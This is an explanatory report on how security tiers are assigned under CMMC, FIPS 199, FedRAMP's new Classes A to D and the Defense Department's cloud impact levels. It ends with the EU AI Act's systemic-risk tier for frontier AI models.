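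During the suspension, the Department of War has kept "select Government-led assessments" as one of its ways to enforce SP 800-171. The legal basis for these assessments is a separate contract clause, which requires contractors to give the assessors full access to their facilities, systems and staff.

The procedures for the suspension do not specify how officials choose the companies. The best available guide is the method the Department of Defense described in 2024. DIBCAC collected information on critical programmes and technologies, the contractors that support them, cyber threats and incidents, and requests from the department's leaders. The CMMC office can also ask DIBCAC to assess a particular company. The department may still use this method, but the procedures do not commit it to doing so.

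If it does, the company that combines the fighter's design data is an obvious candidate for assessment. The valve shop is a less likely one, unless intelligence suggests that someone is attacking it or a programme office asks for a check. This is a sensible way to use a small team, but the stated purpose of these assessments is to enforce the 110 basic requirements, so the fighter company could pass one without anyone testing whether its security team responds to incidents at night.

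The selection method also gives most contractors little reason to expect an assessment. In its first five years, DIBCAC assessed fewer than one in 500 of the department's suppliers. Many suppliers hold no CUI, but the chance of being assessed is still small for those that do. The department could reserve some assessments for companies picked at random from those that have posted a Level 2 self-assessment, which would give every such company some reason to score itself carefully. A few hundred random checks would also give the department a fair estimate of how often self-assessments are wrong, which it needs to decide whether to bring back outside assessments.

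## Rating a cloud system under FIPS 199

A defence contractor's CMMC level depends mainly on the kind of information it holds, whereas a federal agency that wants to run a system on a commercial cloud service has to estimate how much harm a failure of the system's security would cause. It does this under FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, which NIST published in 2004 and has not revised since, according to its document history. The standard covers unclassified federal information and every federal system except national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command.

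The rating measures only the harm a breach would do, so a system that nobody is likely to attack can still have a high rating. NIST expects agencies to combine the rating with what they know about threats and weaknesses when they assess risk.

### Three kinds of loss and three ratings

An agency considers three ways security can fail. Confidentiality is lost when unauthorised people can see the information, such as a stolen patient file in a hospital. Integrity is lost when someone improperly changes or destroys the information, such as by altering a patient's dose, or when people can't trust where it came from. Availability is lost when people can't reach or use the information when they need it, such as when the hospital's records system is down as an ambulance arrives.

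The agency estimates the harm from each kind of loss as low, moderate or high. The table summarises NIST's examples for each rating.

| Rating | Expected harm | The agency's work | Property and money | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | It performs its primary functions noticeably less well | Minor damage or loss | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | It performs its primary functions significantly less well | Significant damage or loss | Significant harm, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
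| High | Severe or catastrophic | It cannot perform one or more of its primary functions | Major damage or loss | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |

One kind of harm is enough to set a rating. If a false entry in a database could kill someone, the database's integrity rating is high even if the agency would lose no money and keep working normally. Harm to people also includes the loss of privacy that the law entitles them to.

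### Rating one type of information

The agency first rates each type of information separately. An information type is a category such as medical, financial or investigative information, which the agency or a specific law may define. NIST writes the result, called a security category (SC), like this:

SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

NIST gives three short examples.

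| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information on a web server | Not applicable | Moderate | Moderate |
| Extremely sensitive law enforcement investigations | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Routine administrative information with no private details | Low | Low | Low |

Public information doesn't need to be kept confidential, but a false notice on an official website could still mislead people. For this reason, NIST allows a rating of "not applicable" only for confidentiality.

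### From information types to a whole system

To rate a system, an agency takes five steps:

1. It lists every type of information that the system will hold. The list should not stop at what users type in. NIST requires agencies to protect password files, encryption keys and similar system information as strictly as the most sensitive user information on the system.
2. It looks up a provisional rating for each type in NIST SP 800-60. Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008), in *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, recommend ratings, with reasons, for information about agencies' missions and about their everyday management.
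3. It adjusts any provisional rating that does not fit its own circumstances, and records why.
4. It takes the highest rating in each of the three columns. Together these form the system's security category. A system cannot have "not applicable" in any column, so the minimum is low.
5. It takes the highest of those three ratings as the system's overall impact level, which determines the security baseline, or starting list of controls.

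Step 4 comes from FIPS 199 and step 5 from its companion, FIPS 200. Section 3.1 of NIST's catalogue of controls, *Selecting Security Control Baselines*, explains that the three ratings often differ, so FIPS 200 uses the high-water mark to reduce them to a single level.

Because both steps take a maximum, the highest entry in the table sets the overall level. One well-founded "high" is enough to put the system on the High baseline. The other ratings still help staff decide what to protect most carefully, but they cannot lower the level.

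An agency also cannot ask for an exemption. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200) says the underlying law has no provision for waiving mandatory standards. An agency that considers its level too high has to show that a rating is wrong or remove the information from the system. It can still tailor individual controls within a baseline.

NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft of a revised SP 800-60, proposed to take better account of privacy and to update the list of information types. NIST took comments until March 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final version since. Agencies therefore still start from provisional ratings that are older than FedRAMP, which makes the third step more important.

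### The contracting system

NIST works through two systems in full. The first, which a contracting office uses for large purchases, holds both sensitive information about contracts not yet advertised and routine administrative information.

| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive contract information | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
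| **The system** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Low** |

In NIST's notation, the last row is:

SC acquisition system = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

NIST does not give reasons for these ratings, but they are easy to defend. A bidder who saw the office's cost estimate could raise its price to match, and someone who altered the requirements could steer the contract to a friend. If the system went down for a day, the purchase would probably be only a day late.

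The system's overall level is moderate, so all the administrative information on it gets moderate protection too. That information would need only the low baseline on a system of its own.

### The power plant

The second example is a control system that distributes electricity to a large military installation. It holds live sensor readings and, again, some routine administrative information.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
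|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| The system, at first | Low | High | High |
| **The system, after adjustment** | **Moderate** | **High** | **High** |

Nobody would gain much from seeing the sensor data, but a false or missing reading could leave the installation without power. The highest entry in each column gives the system an initial rating of low for confidentiality, high for integrity and high for availability.

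The plant's managers then raise confidentiality from low to moderate. They decide that the information types understate what an intruder could learn from the system itself, such as how it processes data and controls the supply. The final category is:

SC SCADA system = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, HIGH)}

SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the usual name for this kind of control system. The adjustment does not change the baseline, because the overall level was already high. It still shows the plant's security staff that the system's design needs more protection than they would infer from the contents of its files.

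The adjustment also corrects for a simplification in the method. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that the programs running on a system need protection too and that agencies could rate them separately, but it assumes for simplicity that the information types already capture the worst case. That is nearly always true for a contracting office, but much of the danger at a power plant comes from what the system can switch off, so the managers had to use their own judgement to correct the first rating.

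### What one step up costs

NIST publishes one security baseline for each impact level, which agencies use for their own systems. FedRAMP has its own lists of controls for cloud providers on the older Rev5 route. The table gives the number of controls and control enhancements (additions that make a control stricter) in the lists FedRAMP issued in June 2026.

| FedRAMP class | Former level | Controls and enhancements | More than the class below |
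|---|---|---|---|
| Class B | Low | 155 | |
| Class C | Moderate | 322 | 167 |
| Class D | High | 409 | 87 |

The list more than doubles from Class B to Class C and grows by about a quarter from Class C to Class D. Class A has no such list. A provider seeking Class A needs a recent result from another security framework, such as a SOC 2 Type II report (a common commercial audit), and must address a short set of FedRAMP rules.

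Some controls cost far more than others. Class C adds a second site that can take over processing, as well as exercises in which testers imitate real attackers. Class D adds software-developer screening and a separate telecommunications provider for the backup connection. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* lists 1,014 controls and enhancements, and even Class D requires well under half of them.

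Each list is one control shorter than in FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*, which gave 156, 323 and 410. FedRAMP removed the control on plans of action and milestones, in which providers promised to fix weaknesses by a certain date. It replaced these plans with a list of accepted weaknesses, because providers had mostly used the plans to tolerate weaknesses for a long time anyway.

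The more important change in 2026, which the count doesn't reflect, is that FedRAMP removed most of the specific values it had set within the controls. Providers now choose many of these values. For example, two Class C providers may both limit failed login attempts but allow different numbers of attempts before locking the account. An agency therefore learns less from the class alone and has to read what the provider decided.

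On the newer 20x route, a higher class mainly requires more proof. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) reported in May that the programme had cut its key security indicators from 60 to 46. Ten of the 14 removed indicators became ordinary FedRAMP rules, and more than 150 rules apply in addition to the indicators. A Class C provider must check each indicator in at least two automated ways, for a total of at least 92 checks. A Class D provider must use at least four ways, for a total of at least 184. Class C also requires six months of past results and Class D requires 18, although a new service can apply before it has that history.

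Providers could not yet seek Class D on the 20x route when the rules came out. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services with release of 2026* (2026) reported that FedRAMP planned a pilot for the first or second quarter of fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027).

### A cloud system for a parks agency

Suppose a parks agency wants to put its campsite bookings, staff rosters and public notices on a cloud service. Someone suggests also using it to receive rescue requests from injured hikers. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from SP 800-60.

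| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Reason for the highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices about trails and opening times | Not applicable | Low | Low | A wrong opening time spoils somebody's afternoon |
| Staff rosters | Low | Low | Low | Managers can rebuild a lost roster by telephone |
| Bookings, with names, home addresses and dates | Moderate | Low | Low | A burglar could learn which homes will be empty |
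| Rescue requests, with locations and injuries | Moderate | High | High | A lost message or a wrong location could cost a life |
| **The system** | **Moderate** | **High** | **High** | |

The overall level is high only because of the rescue requests. The agency would usually look for a Class D service, whose provider has to meet 409 controls on the Rev5 route. If the agency sends rescue requests to a separate system, the rest of the table gives {moderate, low, low}, and the overall level falls to moderate. A Class C service, with 322 controls, would then usually be adequate, and the agency would probably have more services to choose from.

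The agency could also keep the names and addresses elsewhere, leaving only a booking number and a date in the cloud service. Every remaining rating would then be low or not applicable, so a Class B service with 155 controls would usually be enough. This second change would remove another 167 controls, nearly twice as many as the first, even though a leaked address seems much less alarming than a lost rescue request.

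Rescue requests still need a high-impact system after the agency moves them, but a small dispatch system with 30 users is much easier to protect than a booking site open to the public. The two systems also have to be separate in practice. If booking staff can log in to the dispatch system with the same passwords, an attacker who breaks into one system can probably reach the other, and the risk is as high as before despite the lower rating.

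### What the high-water mark leaves out

With three possible ratings for each of three kinds of loss, a system can have 27 different security categories. One of them, {low, low, low}, gives a low overall level, seven give moderate, and 19 give high. A system rated {low, low, high} therefore starts from the same baseline as one rated {high, high, high}, even though the only serious risk for the first is an outage, while disclosure of the second's data could also lead to deaths.

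Setting a system's overall level by its highest rating can waste a good deal of money. For example, an archive of investigative files might be very dangerous to leak but not needed in a hurry. Its category would be {high, low, low}, so its overall level would be high. In FedRAMP's lists, the contingency planning family, which covers backups and recovery, has six controls and enhancements in Class B, 23 in Class C and 35 in Class D. Most of the 29 that Class D adds to Class B help a service survive a failure or recover from it quickly. They do very little to stop a leak, and each additional backup must also be protected.

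The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for the systems that FIPS 199 excludes, avoids this problem. Its Instruction 1253 (CNSSI 1253) keeps the three ratings separate when officials select controls. Under it, the archive would get the stricter controls for confidentiality but only the basic ones for availability.

However, the single level has two advantages. The first is that it allows for one kind of loss leading to another. An attacker who can alter a password file, which is a failure of integrity, can use the new password to read secrets. A system with strong confidentiality controls and weak integrity controls may therefore be less secure than its ratings indicate. CNSSI 1253 can address this by assigning one control to several kinds of loss, but only if those assignments are correct.

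The other advantage matters more for cloud services, because a provider sells the same service to many agencies and can reasonably build for three baselines but not for 27. Keeping the ratings separate seems clearly better for a system that one agency builds for its own use, but the waste from combining them is probably worth accepting for a shared commercial service, particularly because agencies can tailor the controls on their own side. FedRAMP also lets different parts of a cloud service have different security categories, depending on the information each part handles, so a provider may not have to protect its public help pages as strictly as its customers' files.

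### Large collections of harmless records

The high-water mark is meant to prevent under-protection, but it can fail when information becomes more dangerous in bulk, because the maximum of a thousand low ratings is still low. For example, one ranger's roster shows where one person will be on Tuesday, but five years of rosters for every park could show poachers which areas nobody patrols at night.

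The arithmetic misses this because it is based on types of information, not on the number of records or how they combine. The agency has to notice the problem and raise the rating itself, as the power plant's managers did. It could also treat the full collection as a separate information type and rate it by what somebody could learn from all of it. Either approach works, but only if an official considers how someone like a poacher could use the combined data.

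### How bad is "serious"?

NIST's definitions give much less guidance than they seem to. They define moderate harm as "serious", and their examples of serious harm are "significant" damage, "significant" financial loss and "significant" harm to people. They set no thresholds for money lost, people affected or hours of lost service. The clearest line is between moderate and high harm to people, because officials can usually agree on whether a failure could kill someone.

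Some of this vagueness is deliberate, since NIST tells agencies to apply the definitions in the context of their own organisation and the national interest. A loss of $2 million might cripple a small commission but barely affect the Department of Defense. Two agencies can therefore rate the same kind of information differently and both be right. The line between "limited" and "serious" is the vaguest in the standard. In FedRAMP's Rev5 lists it separates 155 controls from 322, so an official with a small budget will be tempted to conclude that the harm is limited.

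The best protection against this is the written reason in step 3, provided it is specific. A reviewer can check "Moderate, because a leak would expose the home addresses of 40,000 campers and the dates when they will be away", whereas "Moderate, because the data is sensitive" is nearly useless. An agency could also set its own thresholds in advance, for example by counting any outage of a primary function that lasts more than two days as serious. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would be the same for every system.

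CMMC mostly avoids this kind of argument because its guidance chiefly has officials look up a category instead of estimating harm. FIPS 199 is less predictable, but it lets an official rate the simple bracket low and the advanced radar high, while CMMC starts both from the same minimum. FIPS 199 ratings can therefore be more accurate, but only if officials know what harm someone could do with the information and are honest about it.

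## Who decides a cloud service's FedRAMP tier

The company that sells a cloud service chooses the service's FedRAMP tier. An agency's FIPS 199 rating applies to its own system, and the agency's authorizing official has to decide whether the service's tier fits that rating.

### Classes and routes in November 2026

On 4 May 2026, FedRAMP replaced the low, moderate and high labels in its marketplace, the public list of certified services, with Classes A to D. In January, it had proposed calling Rev5 services "certified" and 20x services "validated", but it now uses "certified" for both.

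| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2026 | FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026 |
| 3 August 2026 | FedRAMP opened applications for Class A on the 20x route |
| 31 August 2026 | FedRAMP opened applications for 20x Classes B and C |
| 2 November 2026 | FedRAMP announced the first full 20x Class C certification |
| 1 January 2027 | The new rules become mandatory, with grace periods for some of them |
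| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting Rev5 applications |
| 1 February 2028 | The last grace periods end, and services that do not comply lose their certification |
| 31 December 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications remain active until at least this date |

Mondaq's *Time For A Change* (2026) treats the last date as the planned end of all Rev5 certifications, but FedRAMP has promised only that they will not end before then, unless someone with authority over the programme directs otherwise.

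The 20x route still does not offer Class D. According to *FedRAMP Impact Levels* (Carbone, 2026), FedRAMP expected in July to make it formally available in early 2027, but a notice of 16 November moved even the pilot to January. Until 20x Class D opens, a provider that needs Class D has to use Rev5 and find an agency to sponsor it. If the final rules for 20x Class D are not ready by 11 June, new services may have no way to apply for Class D.

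Most certified services still hold the older kind of certification. Carbone reports that FedRAMP's home page showed 564 certified services on 27 November 2026, of which 41 had come through 20x. For the other 523 to move to 20x by the end of 2028, FedRAMP would have to certify about 21 a month, compared with an average of about two a month since it launched 20x in March 2025. That comparison is a little unfair, because FedRAMP was still writing the rules for most of that time, and MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (2026) reports that nearly 100 companies have now entered the pipeline.

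The split among tiers is harder to establish. FedRAMP's *Understanding Baselines and Impact Levels* (2017) put moderate services at nearly 80 per cent of authorized services. That share is too old to apply to today's 564 services, especially as the programme had only a little over 300 in mid-2024. In 2026, FedRAMP still described Class C, the successor to moderate, as the most commonly used class.

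Two services in the same class may also have supplied different evidence. While FedRAMP was developing the final framework, 26 companies received limited pilot certifications, and the final rules for Classes B and C require more assurance than the pilot did. Since 21 October the marketplace has marked pilot certifications separately, so an agency can tell a pilot Class C certification from a full one.

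### What the law makes each body responsible for

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for deciding what security the agency needs. The FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 placed FedRAMP within the General Services Administration and created a board to advise it. The Act also required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, to write the policy on which services FedRAMP covers and how agencies must use it.

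*Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), the OMB memorandum usually called M-24-15, divides the acceptance of risk between two officials. The FedRAMP Director decides how much risk is acceptable in a service that carries FedRAMP's approval, and the agency's authorizing official decides how much is acceptable for the agency. The FedRAMP Board, whose members OMB appoints from among federal technology leaders, sets requirements for the process but is not expected to approve individual services.

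The 2022 Act also limits an agency's ability to question a FedRAMP security assessment. Under M-24-15, if a service is authorized at a given FIPS 199 level, an agency must presume that the assessment is adequate for systems at or below that level. The agency can depart from this presumption if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security, such as a specific legal requirement, or if the evidence is "wholly or substantially deficient".

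The presumption covers the evidence about the service, so it stops an agency from repeating tests that an assessor has already done. An authorizing official can still accept every finding in the assessment and reject the service as unsuitable for the agency's files.

M-24-15 predates the new classes, and its wording doesn't fit them well. "At or below" a FIPS 199 level was a clear rule when FedRAMP certified services at those levels. It now certifies them by class, so agencies rely on a table in which FedRAMP presumes Class C adequate for "most" low- and moderate-impact systems. An official has to consider whether a particular system is an exception, which the older wording did not require.

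### The provider's choice

Suppose a small company sells an online service for storing and sharing documents and has no government customers. FedRAMP advises most companies in this position to start with Class A. Once a federal agency starts using the service, the company has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher. Under the rules for agencies, an agency should not authorise a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class.

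The company then chooses which class to seek. FedRAMP intends Class B for small-scale or light use, Class C for services that a whole agency is likely to use, and Class D for services whose failure could cripple an agency or cause deaths. These descriptions are guidance, and FedRAMP does not assign a class based on what the product does. If customers of a Class B service start storing more sensitive documents in it, the service stays in Class B until the company applies for a higher class.

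A company that chooses the Rev5 route generally still needs a sponsor. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path* describes a temporary exception for some companies that lost a sponsor, or completed a readiness assessment, between January 2025 and March 2026. These companies can apply directly to FedRAMP for a Rev5 certification at Class B or C.

### The assessor and FedRAMP

For Classes B, C and D, an independent assessor recognised by FedRAMP must check whether the company's claims are true, for example whether it removes a former employee's access when it says it does. The assessor does not decide whether the company should have sought a higher class.

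On the Rev5 route the company hires its assessor, as a defence contractor hires a C3PAO, so the assessor has a similar reason to keep its client happy. Unlike in CMMC, agencies considering the service can read the evidence themselves, and their security staff may notice a weakness that a lenient assessor passed over. However, the programme is meant to save agencies work, so their staff may not read the evidence carefully enough to notice.

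FedRAMP's review depends on the route. On the Rev5 route, a sponsor examines the service and authorises its own use of it, and FedRAMP then checks that the package is complete. The 20x route has no sponsor, so FedRAMP judges the evidence itself.

FedRAMP has no contract with the provider and describes its enforcement powers as minimal, but it can withdraw a certification. In July 2026 it tested whether providers responded properly to messages sent to their security inboxes. FedRAMP (2026) gave those that had not until 4 August to submit a plan for correcting the problem, and said it would otherwise revoke their certifications the next day. Revocation is a serious threat to a company with many federal customers. The notice listed most of the affected services by class but still used the old term, "Impact Level", as the heading.

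### The agency's decision

According to FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*, the agency first defines what it will use the service for, rates its own system and selects the controls that the system needs. It compares certified services only after completing these steps. It then configures and tests the one it chooses, and the authorizing official decides whether to permit its use.

The order matters because an agency that starts with the service can easily talk itself into the rating that the service fits. If staff already like a Class C product, they have a reason to call the harm from a leak "serious" instead of "severe", and the definitions are vague enough that they can.

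The provider may have chosen the service's class without knowing what a particular agency will store there. If the agency's need exceeds what that class usually supports, nobody has shown that the service is adequate for that use, and the agency has to address the shortfall itself. An agency that puts low-risk data, such as cafeteria menus, in a Class D service wastes money but takes no extra risk.

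Suitable ratings are not enough to make a system safe. A Class D document service does little to protect confidential files that an agency's staff share through public links. The agency has to read the provider's guide to secure settings, turn off features it does not want and check that its own staff can respond to an incident. FedRAMP therefore tells agencies to authorise the federal system that uses a cloud service, including the settings and safeguards the agency is responsible for, and never the service on its own.

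The formal authorization should identify the approved uses, the information allowed on the system, the required settings and any restrictions. The agency must send FedRAMP a copy. If an office later uploads medical records to a system that the official approved for training materials, a reviewer can check that use against the written limits.

When agencies rate a service separately, they can miss a risk that they share. Suppose 40 agencies use the same service for work that each could manage without for a few days. Each might reasonably rate availability as moderate, but an outage would hit all 40 at once. M-24-15 suggests that groups of agencies authorise heavily used services jointly, because an individual agency's FIPS 199 rating cannot account for this shared risk. CMMC programme offices face the same problem when one contractor collects drawings under several contracts.

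### High-impact files in a Class C service

Suppose an agency already uses a Class C document service, and its investigators want to store case files there, including some that name informants. The agency rates the files high for confidentiality and low for integrity and availability, because a leak could get someone killed but the investigators could manage without the files for a few days. In FedRAMP's old terms, the agency wants to put high-impact records in a moderate-impact service.

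FedRAMP says that agencies can authorise a cloud service at any security categorization. Many officials have believed that the rules forbid this, which FedRAMP calls a misconception. M-24-15 also allows an agency to authorise a service at a higher impact level after tailoring the controls.

| Option | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use a Class D service | Buying a service that offers more evidence | A higher price and probably fewer products to choose from |
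| Get the provider to seek Class D | Sponsoring it on Rev5, or waiting for 20x Class D | A long delay and, for a sponsor, a great deal of work |
| Separate the dangerous files | Keeping informants' names in a high-impact system elsewhere | Investigators have to work in two systems |
| Add compensating controls | Encrypting the files before upload and limiting who can open them | The agency has to run these controls reliably |
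| Correct the rating | Showing that the possible harm is less than the agency first thought | Not honest if a leak could still cost a life |
| Keep the files out | Leaving them in the present system | The present system may be less secure |

Compensating controls could work well for these files. If the agency encrypts them first and keeps the keys, someone who breaks into the provider's computers won't be able to read them. But the service can no longer search the text or show previews, and the investigators may have wanted it for those features. File names may still reveal a lot, so a file called "Interview with J. Smith" needs a more discreet name. The agency also has to protect the keys as carefully as the files, and it will lose the files if it loses every copy of the keys.

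Encryption would not help with the parks agency's rescue requests, which are rated high mainly because someone could die if a message is lost or late. The agency would need another way to receive requests during an outage, such as a staffed telephone line. If that second channel has to work at any hour, the agency may end up paying for most of a high-impact system anyway. Officials therefore need to check which of the three ratings is high, not just the overall level, before they decide that compensating controls are enough.

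The investigators might also want more information from the provider, such as the names of employees who can reach customers' files. An agency can always ask questions about the existing evidence, but FedRAMP (2026) forbids it from requiring extra material from a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. A possible threat to informants' lives is a strong reason, but the agency still has to make that finding and report it.

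If only a few files identify informants, separating them is probably the best choice. The agency would then need high-impact protection only for that small collection, and investigators could still search everything else. If almost every document names an informant, separation would be unreliable, because one mistake by a busy investigator would put a name in the wrong system. The agency should then use a Class D service, or encrypt everything and accept the inconvenience.

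### The Department of Defense's own cloud levels

The Department of Defense adds its own scale for the cloud services it uses. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's computing and communications, grades services at impact levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. An earlier version of the scale also had levels 1 and 3, which the department merged into the others.

| Defense cloud level | Information it is meant for |
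|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified information that is not critical to a mission |
| 4 | CUI |
| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret |

The lower levels start from FedRAMP's moderate baseline. At levels 4 and 5, the department adds requirements, including limits on where providers keep its data and who may administer the systems. Level 6 is outside FedRAMP's scale because even Class D does not cover systems that process classified information.

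The Defense Department's impact levels depend mostly on the kind of information, as CMMC levels do. A restricted drawing of a fighter's fuel valve can fall under three schemes, depending on where it is stored. If a machine shop keeps the drawing on its own network, the shop needs CMMC Level 2. If the shop stores it with a commercial cloud provider, the provider has to meet FedRAMP's moderate baseline or an equivalent. If the department stores it in its own cloud service, the service needs at least impact level 4. According to Carbone, FedRAMP avoided numbers and the word "levels" in its new labels so that people would not confuse them with the department's scale.

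The department has good reasons to ask for more than other agencies do. It faces determined foreign intelligence services, and it knows more than FedRAMP does about what they want. Providers that already have a FedRAMP certification must do further work to sell to the department, but it buys enough cloud services to make that worthwhile for many of them. A small commission that invented its own scale would probably lose suppliers. If 20 agencies each invented a scale, the government would return to the repeated assessments that FedRAMP exists to prevent.

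### What providers and agencies stand to gain

Providers compare the cost of a higher class with the government business it might bring. Class C gives access to most low- and moderate-impact systems, a large market. Class D adds most high-impact systems but requires what FedRAMP calls "an immense investment". FedRAMP advises providers not to go straight to Class C or D unless they have an agency contract that requires it.

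This advice protects small companies from spending money on a certificate that no customer wants. But it can also leave an agency unable to readily use a service for high-impact work until the provider moves to Class D, when the provider won't move until it has a paying customer for that work. An agency in this position will be tempted to rely on compensating controls even if they are a poor fit.

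Some companies are willing to lose money at first. MeriTalk reports that the AI search company Perplexity offers its government product for $0.25 per agency until 31 March 2027. That price can't cover the cost of certification, so Perplexity presumably expects to earn the money back once agencies depend on the product. Larger companies can afford this strategy more easily than the start-ups that FedRAMP hopes to attract.

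Agencies want useful services quickly, but the authorizing official who signs the decision is accountable if something goes wrong. Agencies don't have to sponsor a service under the 20x route, though someone still has to be the first to trust the new kind of evidence. According to FedTech, most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package as of May 2026.

A cautious official might ask for Class D every time, because nobody would blame the official for requiring too much evidence if the service leaked data, and the cost would come out of the agency's budget. M-24-15 partly limits this by allowing an agency to make a FedRAMP authorization a condition of a contract only if enough vendors hold one for effective competition, or if an exception to the competition rules applies. A hurried official might be tempted to rely on the provider's certificate alone and skip the work on the agency's own settings.

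Auditors could discourage both habits. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* warns officials that OMB, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office can all audit how they use cloud services. Audits that FedRAMP took part in have already produced findings against agencies for following outdated processes or not adopting FedRAMP's. So an official can get into trouble for demanding too much from a provider as well as too little.

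FedRAMP also cites a March 2026 report, *Best Practices for Cloud Computing*, in which the inspectors general's council described many failures by agencies to meet their responsibilities for cloud services. FedRAMP's account of these audits covers process and gives no figure for how often agencies choose the wrong impact level. An auditor could estimate this by re-rating a sample of systems without seeing the agencies' ratings, then comparing the two sets. The most useful systems to sample would be those rated moderate that run on Class C services, because an agency under pressure to use a popular product has the most to gain there from a rating one step too low.

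## Who assigns tiers to frontier AI models now

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. The companies that build these models mostly decide for themselves how dangerous each one is. In the United States, most government rules classify developers, as state laws do, or agencies' uses of AI, as federal policy does, rather than models. The European Union comes closest to having a government tier for the models themselves.

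### The European Union's systemic-risk tier

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two tiers for general-purpose models. A model is in the lower tier if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyber attack or make a biological weapon.

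A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law with a short guide, sets out a presumption that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common way to estimate the number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The Act counts compute cumulatively, so 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations of later training would push the model over it.

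The provider does this calculation itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A company may therefore have to report a model before it finishes training it. Such early reporting is one advantage of measuring compute, since nobody can test what a model does before it exists.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The argument has to rest on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model stays in the upper tier. A defence contractor has no similar right to argue for a lower CMMC level.

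The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the model's size, its training data, its test results and the number of people and businesses that use it. The Commission's guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission might therefore designate a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations if it could work alone for hours on other people's computers.

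The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but its guide to Article 52 does not name any.

### The argument over the EU threshold

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new act of the European Parliament, and it has been under pressure to do so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

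An internal note made the review a priority for 2026 but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. As of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments to the Act, Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

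A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper, including some that are no longer near the frontier. But if the Commission raised the threshold, more of the models that reach dangerous abilities with relatively little compute would fall below it. Officials would then have to find those models themselves and designate them one at a time.

### What follows from the EU tier

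A defence contractor with CUI gets a list of 110 requirements, while the provider of a model with systemic risk has a general duty to assess and reduce that risk, with much less detail on how to do so. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep updated. Most of the relevant providers have instead signed a voluntary Code of Practice.

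The EU decides which models are in the upper category, but under the code, each provider should define its own tiers for each systemic risk from those models. The provider should base these tiers mainly on what a model can do and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

Providers that follow the code also have to name the people who are responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This resembles the division of work among a programme office, a contractor and an assessor, except that the provider assigns all four roles.

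The Commission has stronger powers to check the result than FedRAMP has over cloud providers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model, require safeguards, take a model off the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to try informal talks with providers before using these powers.

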